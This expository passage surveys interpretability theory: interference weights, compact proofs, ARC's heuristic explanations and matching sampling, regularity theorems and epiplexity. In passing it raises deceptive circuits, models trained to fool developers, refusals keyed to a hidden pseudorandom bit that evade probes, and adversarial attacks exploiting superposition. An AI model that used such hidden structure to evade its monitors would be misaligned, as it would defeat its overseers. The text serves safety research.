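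Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the team deletes the weight. It is positive for a weight that improves predictions and negative for a harmful one. If the target token never comes next, deleting a weight w with a source of strength 1 changes the loss by

ln(1 − p(1 − e⁻ʷ)),

which is negative whenever w is positive. A positive weight like the one from "IN" to "utions" is therefore always harmful, but not necessarily by much. With p equal to one in a million and w = 3, the harm is about a millionth of a nat (the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms).

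Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness gave a much more sensible list. The top tokens were all plausible capital-letter continuations, with "T" first and "E" second. The "utions" weight scored about a thousand times lower than the best ones. But large weights sometimes did help, such as those from a feature that detects Chinese text towards pieces of Chinese characters.

In other cases, neither size nor effectiveness was enough. A feature for the ends of French and other European words had large, useless weights towards Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved these down but left other harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones. A feature that detects new lines in code received its largest positive weights from text positions, but a second set of position signals, arriving through attention, almost exactly cancelled them. Someone who read only the direct weights would have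 concluded that the feature depended on position, when it hardly did.

Across the whole model, the most effective weights were almost all helpful. In each of the six families of connections, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times higher than any harmful one. Weights with mid-range scores could be helpful or harmful. Scores varied continuously over about ten orders of magnitude, with no clear gap between effective and ineffective weights, so any cut-off between mechanism and noise would be the researcher's choice.

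The team then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

A rise of 0.01 nats in loss lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%, and a rise of 0.07 lowers it by about 7%. This is good evidence that most virtual weights have a negligible effect on average prediction. But with 85% of them removed, the description is still 17 times as large as the original model. Removing 99% brings it down to about the original model's size but badly hurts performance.

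Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights, using a billion tokens of text. Of these, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect, so helpful weights were only slightly more common than harmful ones. The true share is uncertain because the measured sign of a very small effect is partly due to chance, but it was still tens of per cent when the team counted only statistically clear cases.

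Helpful and harmful weights differ much more in total effect than in number. The helpful weights in the sample had about 13 times as much total effect as the harmful ones. Just 2.4% of all the weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. Keeping 2.4% would leave about eight million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model has. These figures add up the effects of deleting weights one at a time, so they may not predict the effect of deleting many at once.

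Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading the model's circuits, and that researchers also need a better basis, or set of units, for writing the weights. Suppose 1,000 tokens that end words each make 1,000 tokens that begin words more likely. Writing this token by token takes a million weights, all of them helpful. Writing it with one feature for "end of a word" and another for "start of a word" takes 2,001 weights: 1,000 into the first feature, one between the features, and 1,000 out of the second. No ranking of the million weights would reveal this shorter description, because the problem is the choice of structured class rather than noise. Describing a block of a graph by listing its edges has the same problem.

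Neurons might be part of a better basis in larger models. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would make it easier to compare connections throughout a network.

Cammarata doubts that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons and disputes the original evidence for superposition. In the best-known example, an image network seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata argues that no later neuron read the combination back out. The "utions" weight doesn't depend on whether Cammarata is right, because it connects an input token directly to an output token, without any neurons or learned features in between. Some overlap between tokens is unavoidable because 4,096 tokens cannot all have perpendicular directions in 256 dimensions.

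### Noise from competing demands

Training leaves harmful weights in place for at least two reasons. It barely corrects a weight that has almost no effect on the loss, and it can't change one virtual weight without changing others. For example, moving the direction of "IN" away from "utions" also changes its overlap with thousands of other tokens, and some of those overlaps may get worse.

Physicists call a system frustrated when no arrangement of its parts minimizes the energy of every interaction at once. The usual example is a triangle of three magnets, each pointing up or down. The energy of each pair is lowest when its two magnets point in opposite directions. Two of the magnets can do so, but the third must then match one of them. In a large lattice of such triangles, a huge number of irregular patterns tie for the lowest energy, and which one appears is partly a matter of chance.

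Superposition creates a similar conflict. The loss would be lower if the directions of unrelated features were perpendicular, but there are too few dimensions for all of them to be. For three features in a plane, the best compromise can be to space the directions evenly, in a triangle, but thousands of features can be arranged in very many irregular ways with nearly equal loss.

This irregularity can appear even with unlimited, perfectly symmetrical data. One example is a network trained to remove random noise from a list in which only two or three entries are 1 and the rest are 0. If the network has more hidden neurons than list entries, training can find a regular solution whose weights take only five different values. With 3,072 entries and 1,024 hidden neurons, the weights still form a few clusters but scatter almost at random within each one.

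The scatter develops in two stages. Early in training, each input weight moves towards a positive value, a negative value or zero. No pattern of these values makes all the overlaps equal, so the pattern ends up close to random. Some features then overlap more than others, and training adjusts each weight slightly to compensate. A simplified theory predicts Gaussian adjustments, but the actual adjustments are only partly Gaussian, so there may be more structure to find.

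More or cleaner data wouldn't remove this scatter in the weights. A few summary statistics may be enough to predict its average effect, as the standard deviation was for the tail of the threshold neuron. But the exact values minimise the loss given the coarse pattern of positive, negative and zero weights, so rounding every weight to the centre of its cluster would make the network slightly worse. The scatter is arbitrary, because another training run would produce a different one, but the rest of the network has adapted to it.

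### Whether safety researchers can ignore interference

Olah and colleagues think the importance of interference weights depends on what a researcher wants to know. These weights are real connections, so predicting a model's response to every possible input requires including them. They are mostly a distraction when the aim is to find out what training has built into the model, such as a circuit for deceiving users. The team thinks alignment researchers can probably ignore them, or at least that they matter much less than useful weights, but isn't fully convinced. It also suggests that this may determine whether anyone can analyse a whole model's mechanisms, as opposed to its behaviour on one prompt at a time.

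The main reason for doubt is a suspected link with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network fail. Interference could explain the link. With 100,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, ten random features add noise of about 0.1 to the reading of another feature. But an attacker can choose the ten features whose directions overlap most with the target's. Their overlaps average about 0.12, so together they add about 1.2, more than the target feature would add if it were present. Five of these features would be enough to cross the threshold of 0.5.

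The attacker could also spread the attack across many features. Raising each of the 1,000 best-aligned features by only 0.02 would raise the reading by about 1.7, as long as no earlier threshold removed such faint activity. The √(k/d) formula doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the active features are chosen independently of the directions. *The Ball and the Box* draws the same distinction between reliability on independently chosen inputs and robustness against an adversary.

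*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested the link between superposition and adversarial examples in three experiments, using toy models and ResNet18, an image classifier. It concluded that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Superposition may also help explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. If correlations in the data lead separate networks to arrange features similarly, as they did in the networks with 90 classes, the same features will interfere in each.

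This limits what we can conclude about safety from the measurements by Turner and colleagues. They calculated effectiveness and helpfulness on the kind of text the model was trained on, where other paths reliably outweigh the connection from "IN" to "utions". An attacker would look for text where the other paths fail to outweigh that connection. Removing 70% of the virtual weights barely changes the average loss, but it could make the model easier to attack, harder to attack or neither. Attacking the full and reduced versions with the same inputs would test this directly.

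## Explaining a network by presuming randomness until structure is shown

Attacking a network tests only the inputs that somebody tries, whereas a proof could cover every input. But anyone who proves something about a network has to assume that unexplained errors add up in the worst possible way, unless they can show that the errors cancel out. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have therefore given up on proof. They presume that whatever nobody has explained is random and revise their estimates when someone points out structure.

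### Proofs about networks that find the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents proofs about 151 small transformers that had each learned to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the team could check them all, and found an average accuracy of 99.92%.

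All the networks work in much the same way. A single attention head gives each number in the list a weight and passes on a weighted mixture. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, so a number that is 5 larger than another gets nearly 500 times the weight. The largest number dominates the mixture, so the network copies it to the output.

Running a network on every input proves its accuracy, but the proof is very long. The team used what they knew about the method to write shorter proofs, which guarantee a lower accuracy.

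| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bound some parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding the bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

Simplified inputs contain at most three different numbers. Checking the network on these inputs is enough because attention produces mixtures. For example, if the network is right on every simplified list that contains 40, ends in 12 and takes its remaining numbers from 5, 20, 40 and 12, it must also be right on the list 5, 20, 40, 12.

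To get below 34 million operations, the team had to find the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which loses information. Suppose one part contributes 0 when the last number is even and 10 when it is odd, while another does the reverse. The total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives a lower bound of 0. We can avoid the loss by averaging the second part for each value of the last number and adding that average to the first part before taking minimums. This raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

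Parts that look like noise cause a similar loss. The attention head's scores depend very slightly on the order of the numbers. This dependence is negligible by the usual deletion test, since removing it changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. In a proof, though, the team couldn't delete it and had to give it the most damaging values possible, which they call a pessimal ablation.

The problem compounds when several approximations follow one another. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices, and a single pattern, attention rising with the size of the number, is about 620 times as strong as the next one. Keeping only that pattern in the finished table causes little error. But calculating the finished table takes a lot of computation, so Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix first and bounding what was left over. The bound on the combined error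 was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The leftovers clearly don't align, but the researchers had no short argument to prove it, and they suspect that often there isn't one that people could understand.

The same problem loosened the bound that Yip and colleagues proved for modular addition.

### Heuristic explanations

ARC funded the work on compact proofs and concluded from it that provable guarantees won't work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that it is generally very hard to prove that something lacks structure. For example, if we treat the digits of π as random, we would guess that a tenth of them are zeros. Mathematicians are confident that this is true, but they haven't proved it.

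A heuristic explanation extends this kind of reasoning to a computation. It is an estimate that presumes independence except where someone has pointed out structure, and unlike a proof, it is open to revision.

Interpretability researchers already reason this way. Suppose an early neuron in an image network detects curves and has suitable weights to a later neuron that also seems to detect curves. Researchers conclude that the first neuron drives the second. To prove it, they would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal, but they normally presume that none does until somebody finds one.

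Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for the networks that find the largest number. It roughly follows the proof with simplified inputs, but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

### Surprise accounting

A heuristic explanation can be worthless, since "it all happened by chance" is one too. ARC scores explanations by adding up two kinds of surprise:

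total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise. Each yes-or-no fact that the explanation takes from the network without explaining it also counts as 1 bit.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two trees of seven AND and OR gates each, with NOT gates scattered along the wires. A last gate combines the results of the two trees. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

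| What someone has noticed | Bits for the explanation | Presumed chance of TRUE | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 0.78 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates follow a pattern | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss. An OR gate is true unless both its inputs are false, which happens a quarter of the time if the inputs are random and independent. Noting the OR adds 1 bit to the explanation and lowers the surprise of each output from 1 bit to log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits.

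The NOT gates reveal a link between the two trees. At the inputs, exactly one wire in each corresponding pair has a NOT gate, so the two wires always carry opposite values. In each later pair, either both wires have a NOT gate or neither does. Checking all 15 pairs takes 15 bits. If two corresponding gates have different types, their outputs stay opposite, and if they have the same type, the relation disappears. Without looking at the types, we presume the two cases are equally likely, so the correlation halves at every layer, from −1 at the inputs to −0.125 at the last gate. The two results are then slightly less likely to both be false, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.78.

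The last observation, which takes 7 more bits, is that wherever one tree has an AND, the other has an OR. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the second tree always outputs the opposite of the first. One of the two must therefore be true, which leaves nothing more to explain.

The total combines two of the four conditions for ignoring a remainder. The first part grows with the number of pieces in the explanation, and the second measures how much the explanation leaves unexplained. By this measure, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorised facts, such as the telephone number on a web page, if no other explanation has a lower total.

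The same idea gives a rule for when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC compares the total with the number of bits of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there's no reason to expect a better one. In this case the circuit's designer had drawn one tree at random and built the other as its negation, so there was no further structure to find.

ARC hopes to find explanations for real networks automatically, by adjusting them step by step to lower the total. The circuit suggests that this could be difficult, because noticing the pattern of NOT gates saves less than a tenth of a bit, even though it nearly completes the explanation. Noticing only the first eight pairs would raise the total to about 115 bits, because unknown NOT gates later in the circuit could restore or reverse the relation.

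### The matching sampling principle

By 2025, ARC had a more concrete target of estimating a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. *Competing with sampling* explains why this would help with safety. Suppose a catastrophe requires three events, each with probability one in a million. We would need about 10¹⁸ random samples to see it once. If the network's structure shows that these events are independent, we can estimate each probability from a few million samples and multiply the results.

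The matching sampling principle is a conjecture that an estimator like this always exists. For every network design there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights a short explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the list of weights. Given the explanation and any tolerance ε, the estimator should

- take no longer, up to a constant factor, than 1/ε² runs of the network,
- have a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what averaging 1/ε² random runs would give, and
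- be mechanistic.

As the problem is stated, the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the network's input into two parts, fixes one at random, and asks for the network's average output over the other. A short explanation can't list the answers for every possible value of the fixed part.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose an explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0, and the estimator checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator must answer 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 observed outputs and still presumes that the rest average 0. If the output really is always 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why.

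The principle doesn't require an explanation for everything. For example, a circuit with 100 binary inputs might output 1 on 49% of its possible input settings because only the first ten inputs matter and 502 of their 1,024 settings happen to give 1. The explanation has to include the fact that only ten inputs matter. There is no reason for the number 502, so the estimator has to count the settings that give 1.

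### Passing statistics through a random network

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, met this target for networks with several hidden layers of n neurons each and independent Gaussian weights. The task is to estimate the average output of a given network of this kind over Gaussian inputs.

The method never runs the network on an input. Instead it describes each layer's activations by their cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the means. The second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure departures from a Gaussian distribution, for which they are all zero. For a variable X with mean 0, for instance, the fourth cumulant is E[X⁴] − 3E[X²]², where E stands for the average. In general, the average of a product is a sum over all the ways of dividing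 its factors into groups, with one cumulant for each group. With two factors,

E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y),

so κ(X, Y) is the covariance.

A two-neuron example shows how the statistics pass from layer to layer. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1, and suppose the first layer computes z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Both outputs have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. This step is exact because the cumulants of a weighted sum follow from those of its terms.

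After ReLU, each output has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. If z₁ and z₂ have correlation ρ, the covariance of the outputs is

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …,

which is 0.180 for ρ = 0.6. Wu and colleagues get such series from Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables.

Now suppose a neuron in the next layer receives y = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), which has mean 0 and variance 2 × 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322. If we treat y as Gaussian, the average of ReLU(y) is about 0.23, but the true value is about 0.18. The Gaussian assumption fails because y is exactly zero whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative, which happens 35% of the time. The higher cumulants measure such departures from a Gaussian. In a wide layer, each neuron adds up hundreds of terms, so its input is much closer to Gaussian and the corrections are smaller.

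ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes this as alternating between deduction, which carries out one step of the computation exactly, and projection, which simplifies the result so that the description doesn't grow too large. Accuracy depends on what projection discards. In a random network with 256 neurons per layer, two different neurons typically have a correlation of around 0.06, and the first term of the series above gives their covariance to within about 2%. For a neuron paired with itself, the correlation ρ is 1, and the first term gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

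If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues prove that their best version reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so their method is faster by a factor of n. The theorem assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the width n grows, that ε² is at most about 1/n², and that the activation functions are polynomials instead of ReLU.

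The experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These figures count arithmetic operations. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often run slower than sampling because nobody has seriously tried to optimize the code.

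The most encouraging results for safety were on rare events. Wu and colleagues mechanistically estimated the probability that an output neuron's input exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. The mechanistic estimate had a relative error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that.

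Deep networks are harder, and in 2026 ARC launched a public contest to find better algorithms for them, allowing any method, including sampling. In the first phase, the entry *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* gained more from improving sampling than from refining the analytic estimates. It adjusts the random inputs so that their means and covariances are exactly right, which roughly halved the error at the last layer. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch (2026)*, an entry for networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, mixes three parts of a propagated estimate with one part of a sampled one, and the mixture is more accurate than either estimate alone.

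Before the contest began, ARC argued in the comments on *ARC progress update matching sampling* that clever sampling methods beat simple sampling by exploiting structure, and that a mechanistic estimator can exploit the same structure. That may be true of the best possible estimator, but ARC doesn't yet have one for deep networks, even random ones.

### Trained networks

All these networks have random weights, so the presumption of randomness is correct by construction. Training, however, selects weights for their effects, and may create the dependences that the method ignores.

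Let a and b be independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let c = ab. Any two of the three are independent, so their means and covariances match those of three independent coin tosses. But a neuron that fires only when all three are +1 fires a quarter of the time, whereas it would fire an eighth of the time if all three were independent. The dependence shows up only in the third-order cumulant, much as correlations with linear waves fail to detect a quadratic wave. Such dependences are weak in a random network, but a trained network's computation may rely on them. *Competing with sampling* reports that ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even for a network with two layers of weights if the second has been trained, because the largest cumulants may no longer be the low-order ones.

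Some evidence suggests that trained networks can be simpler than this worst case. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form (2025)* approximated trained networks with quadratic polynomials, which explained over 95% of the variance in the networks' outputs even at the end of training. But the unexplained few per cent could include all the rare behaviour a safety researcher wants to know about.

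ARC has analyzed some very small trained networks in detail. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, describes networks that take a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

| Weights in the network | Length of list | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Explained in about 40 bits |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Estimate roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate |

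The smallest network compares two scores, and the difference between them is a linear function of the two inputs in each of six regions. In four of the regions, checking which input has the larger coefficient is enough. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. This implies one error in every 13,000 lists, very close to the measured rate. The explanation takes 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied.

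Checking regions one by one doesn't scale, because their number grows exponentially with depth. In the largest of the three networks, ARC looked for features instead. It found that one of the 16 neurons tracks the largest number up to the step before last, and that four others calculate closely related quantities. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that were hard to analyze this way. ARC used the idea to build by hand a network that is right 99% of the time, but could not turn it into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy, partly because treating small weights as zero introduced errors.

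Wu and colleagues suggest borrowing from Tao's account of structure and randomness. They would treat a trained network's weights as a random component plus a structured one that training selected to lower the loss. ARC has considered describing the weights as a random draw from some structured distribution, but says this doesn't quite work as stated.

### Presumed harmless or proved harmless

In combinatorics, a theorem limits how much the pseudorandom part can change the count of progressions, and that limit holds whatever else is discovered about the set. A heuristic explanation has no such limit on its error. Someone who had noticed only the pattern of NOT gates would have estimated the probability of TRUE as 0.78, and nothing in the explanation would have shown that the correct value was 1. The theorem about random networks does bound the error, but only on average over random weights.

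So the choice of presumptions matters a great deal, and nobody knows the right ones for a real network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay published by ARC, acknowledges this. Its example is the Liouville function λ(n), which is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors (counting repeats) and −1 if the number is odd. To estimate the average of λ up to N = 2³⁰, we could presume that each value is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and that different values are uncorrelated. If we then calculate m of the values, the mechanistic estimate is their sum divided by N, whereas sampling would divide the sum by m.

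Mathematicians proved long ago that the average tends to zero. The Riemann hypothesis, now a theorem, gives a much sharper bound: the sum of λ up to N is not much larger than √N, so the average up to 2³⁰ should be roughly 1/32,768 or less. The hypothesis limits the sum but leaves open whether λ(n) and λ(n + 1), for instance, are correlated. The essay, written before the proof, is therefore wrong to say that the lack of correlation would also follow from the hypothesis.

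Some values of λ are correlated. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2n) is always −λ(n). If we have calculated λ(n) but not λ(2n), the simple estimate counts λ(n) and treats λ(2n) as zero, although the two must cancel. Once somebody points this out, we can correct the estimate, just as allowing for divisibility corrected the count of three-term progressions in the primes.

ARC replies to the objection by saying that this can always be done. By the no-coincidence principle, a presumption that fails badly must fail for a reason, and that reason can be added to the explanation as advice. But this only implies that good advice exists, and doesn't help a researcher decide whether the advice collected so far is enough. The essay also concedes that ARC has no catalogue of the kinds of structure and doesn't fully understand any nontrivial example of this sort. ARC hopes to gather the advice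 during training by recording each piece of structure as it forms, partly because someone could obfuscate a finished network so thoroughly that its weights revealed nothing.

Real inputs add another difficulty, since nobody can deduce from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for homework help. The essay allows such facts to be learned from samples, on the grounds that training may have shaped a model to look good to its developers, or even to fool them, but nothing has shaped the data in that way.

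In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, says it is very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. ARC needs these explanations to be not much harder to find than the phenomena themselves, and he puts the chance of that at less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

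Researchers can test a presumption of randomness by using it to estimate an ordinary error rate, then running the network on sampled inputs to measure that rate. A large mismatch shows that a presumption was wrong. They can't run this check for a catastrophe that happens once in 10¹⁸ runs, although a mechanistic estimate would be most useful there. An estimator that has matched sampling on common events could still miss a single dependence that makes the rare event more likely than estimated.

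## Structure that looks random to every feasible test

Researchers can miss a dependence because nobody looked for it or because no feasible search would find it. Cryptographers create the second kind on purpose. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a seed, such as 256 coin tosses, into a much longer string, such as a million bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of JAX, a software library for training neural networks. JAX makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

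With unlimited time, anyone could recognise the generator's output by trying every seed. At a billion billion seeds per second, that would take more than 10⁵¹ years. If the generator is secure, no fast test does noticeably better than guessing at whether a string came from a random seed or from real coin tosses. (The existence of secure generators is an assumption, but modern cryptography depends on it.)

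Whether the generator's output counts as structured depends on the class of structured objects. If the class contains every string the generator can produce, one member accounts for the whole output. If the class is instead a list of a million fast tests chosen before the seed, the output will almost certainly have no noticeable correlation with any of them.

### A split for any class of tests

The weak structure theorem works for any finite class, but its structured part can take impossible values, such as a probability of 1.3. *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2009) proves a version that avoids this.

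Let g be any function with values between 0 and 1 on a finite set of inputs, such as the probability that a model refuses each possible request. Choose a class of tests, which also have values between 0 and 1, and a tolerance ε. The theorem provides a function h, again with values between 0 and 1, such that every test f in the class satisfies

|average of f·g − average of f·h| ≤ ε.

We can compute h from a few of the tests, however complicated g is. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023) gives the number of tests as a constant times 1/ε².

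A slightly modified greedy loop gives this number. It starts with h equal to 1/2 everywhere. As long as some test f has an inner product with g − h larger than ε in absolute value, the loop adds εf to h, or subtracts it if the inner product is negative. It then sets any value of h above 1 to 1 and any value below 0 to 0, which never takes h further from g because g is always between 0 and 1. Each round reduces the average squared difference between g and h by more than ε². This average starts at 1/4 or less, so there are at most 1/(4ε²) rounds, or 100 for ε = 0.05.

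Trevisan and colleagues also use the theorem to prove a dense model theorem like the one behind Green and Tao's result on the primes.

### What a set of probes can certify

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether some property is present. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 probes and a proposed account, h, of when a model refuses requests. The account passes if h has almost the same correlation with every probe as the actual refusals do. The theorem guarantees that, whatever the model is doing, some fairly simple h passes. Passing is therefore weak evidence that h describes the model's mechanism.

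For example, a model might refuse a request if exactly one of two properties is present. If each property is independently present half the time, knowing whether one is present gives no information about whether the model will refuse. Probing each property separately would therefore not contradict the account that the model "refuses half the time, at random", even though this account predicts individual refusals no better than a coin toss. A test that combined the two probes would show that the refusals aren't random.

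Cryptography makes this problem much worse. Suppose the model refuses whenever a pseudorandom bit, computed from the request with a secret key, equals 1. The same account passes every fast test that uses the request but not the key. A probe that reads activations has a better chance of detecting the bit, because the network must compute it somewhere, but the researcher still has to find where.

Passing the tests does guarantee that h's averages over large groups are close to g's. If a probe picks out 20% of requests and ε is 0.01, the refusal rate that h predicts for that group is within 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 of the true rate. For a group that makes up 1% of requests, the permitted error is 1, which any prediction would satisfy. For a yes-or-no g, Trevisan and colleagues also show that no function in the class can have much less than half of h's average error, so an observer limited to those tests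 can't do much better than h, even if h predicts g poorly.

Trevisan and colleagues show that, for some functions g, every account below a given size fails a moderately larger test. But *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) proves that every yes-or-no function has some account that passes tests much larger than itself. The proof, like that of the strong structure theorem, enlarges the account and the tests together until a round makes little progress. The account's size depends on g and could be very large. For n-bit inputs, ε = 0.1 and tests as large as the hundredth power of the account's size, the upper bound on that size is n raised to the power 10³⁰⁰.

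Researchers in algorithmic fairness arrived at the same condition independently. They call a predictor multiaccurate if its predictions are right on average in every group on a list. Multicalibration also requires the predictions to be right on average among the members of each group who receive the same prediction. Suppose a hospital's model gives half its patients over age 80 a 20% risk of readmission and the other half an 80% risk. If the true rates are 40% and 60%, the average prediction of 50% is correct, so the model satisfies multiaccuracy for this group but not multicalibration.

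Casacuberta and colleagues explain that we can always divide the inputs into about 1/ε pieces so that, within each piece that isn't too small, g looks to the tests like tosses of a coin with a fixed bias. The pieces are the structure, and the variation within them is pseudorandom. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) found that, for graphs, multiaccuracy corresponds to Frieze and Kannan's weak regularity lemma, and a strict form of multicalibration to Szemerédi's full version.

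### Three measures of structure

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. It measures all the information in the string, so a record of a million coin tosses has close to the highest complexity possible for its length, even though it contains nothing to learn.

Sophistication is meant to measure only the structure in a string. It is the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. "Typical" means that, once we know the set, picking out the string takes nearly as many bits as picking out a random member would. *The Structure of Data and Machine Learning* (2022) interprets Tao's split this way, with the set as the structure and the string as a random element of it. On this view, a program that learns from photographs is searching for the set of plausible photographs.

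Both measures allow programs to run for as long as they like. Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, sets a time limit. It applies to a source of data X rather than to a single string. Among the programs P that can calculate the probability of any string within the time limit, we choose the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The first term is the epiplexity, the structure that an observer with that much time can use. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the information that still looks random to that observer. The table gives all three measures for strings of a million bits.

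| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Sophistication | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Tiny | Tiny | Tiny | About 0 |
| Coin tosses | About 1,000,000 bits | Tiny | Tiny | About 1,000,000 bits |
| Generator's output | At most 256 bits plus the generator's code | At most the generator's code | Tiny | About 1,000,000 bits |

The generator's output has almost as low a Kolmogorov complexity as the row of zeros. Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity and time-bounded entropy nevertheless do not distinguish it from coin tosses for polynomial-time observers, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. The output's time-bounded entropy is within about two bits of the maximum, apart from a negligible term.

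The time limit also matters for trained networks. AlphaZero learned to play board games from the rules alone. A short program containing the rules, the training algorithm and a random seed can reproduce its weights, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is low. But someone without enough compute to rerun the training can't use that program, and to them the weights may contain a great deal of structure.

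None of these measures is easy to use. A theorem of Gregory Chaitin implies that a given system of axioms can't prove that any particular string's complexity, and hence its sophistication, exceeds some limit, often only a few thousand bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if secure cryptography is possible, some data sources have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the string's length. But the proof doesn't identify these sources, and it guarantees only a modest amount of structure. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity for real data by training a network and measuring the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the estimate is 500,000 bits. This method relies on a heuristic argument, and a more rigorous alternative is harder to carry out. *Compositional Objectives*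 (2026) adds that neither method gives an easily computed signal that could guide a network's training directly.

Epiplexity can also count a rare but important rule as noise. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, applies to one input in a million and saves 10 bits each time. In a dataset of 10 million inputs it saves only 100 bits, so the best program leaves it out. In a dataset of a billion inputs it saves 10,000 bits, so the best program includes it. A safety researcher might care about the rule in either case.

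### The no-coincidence principle

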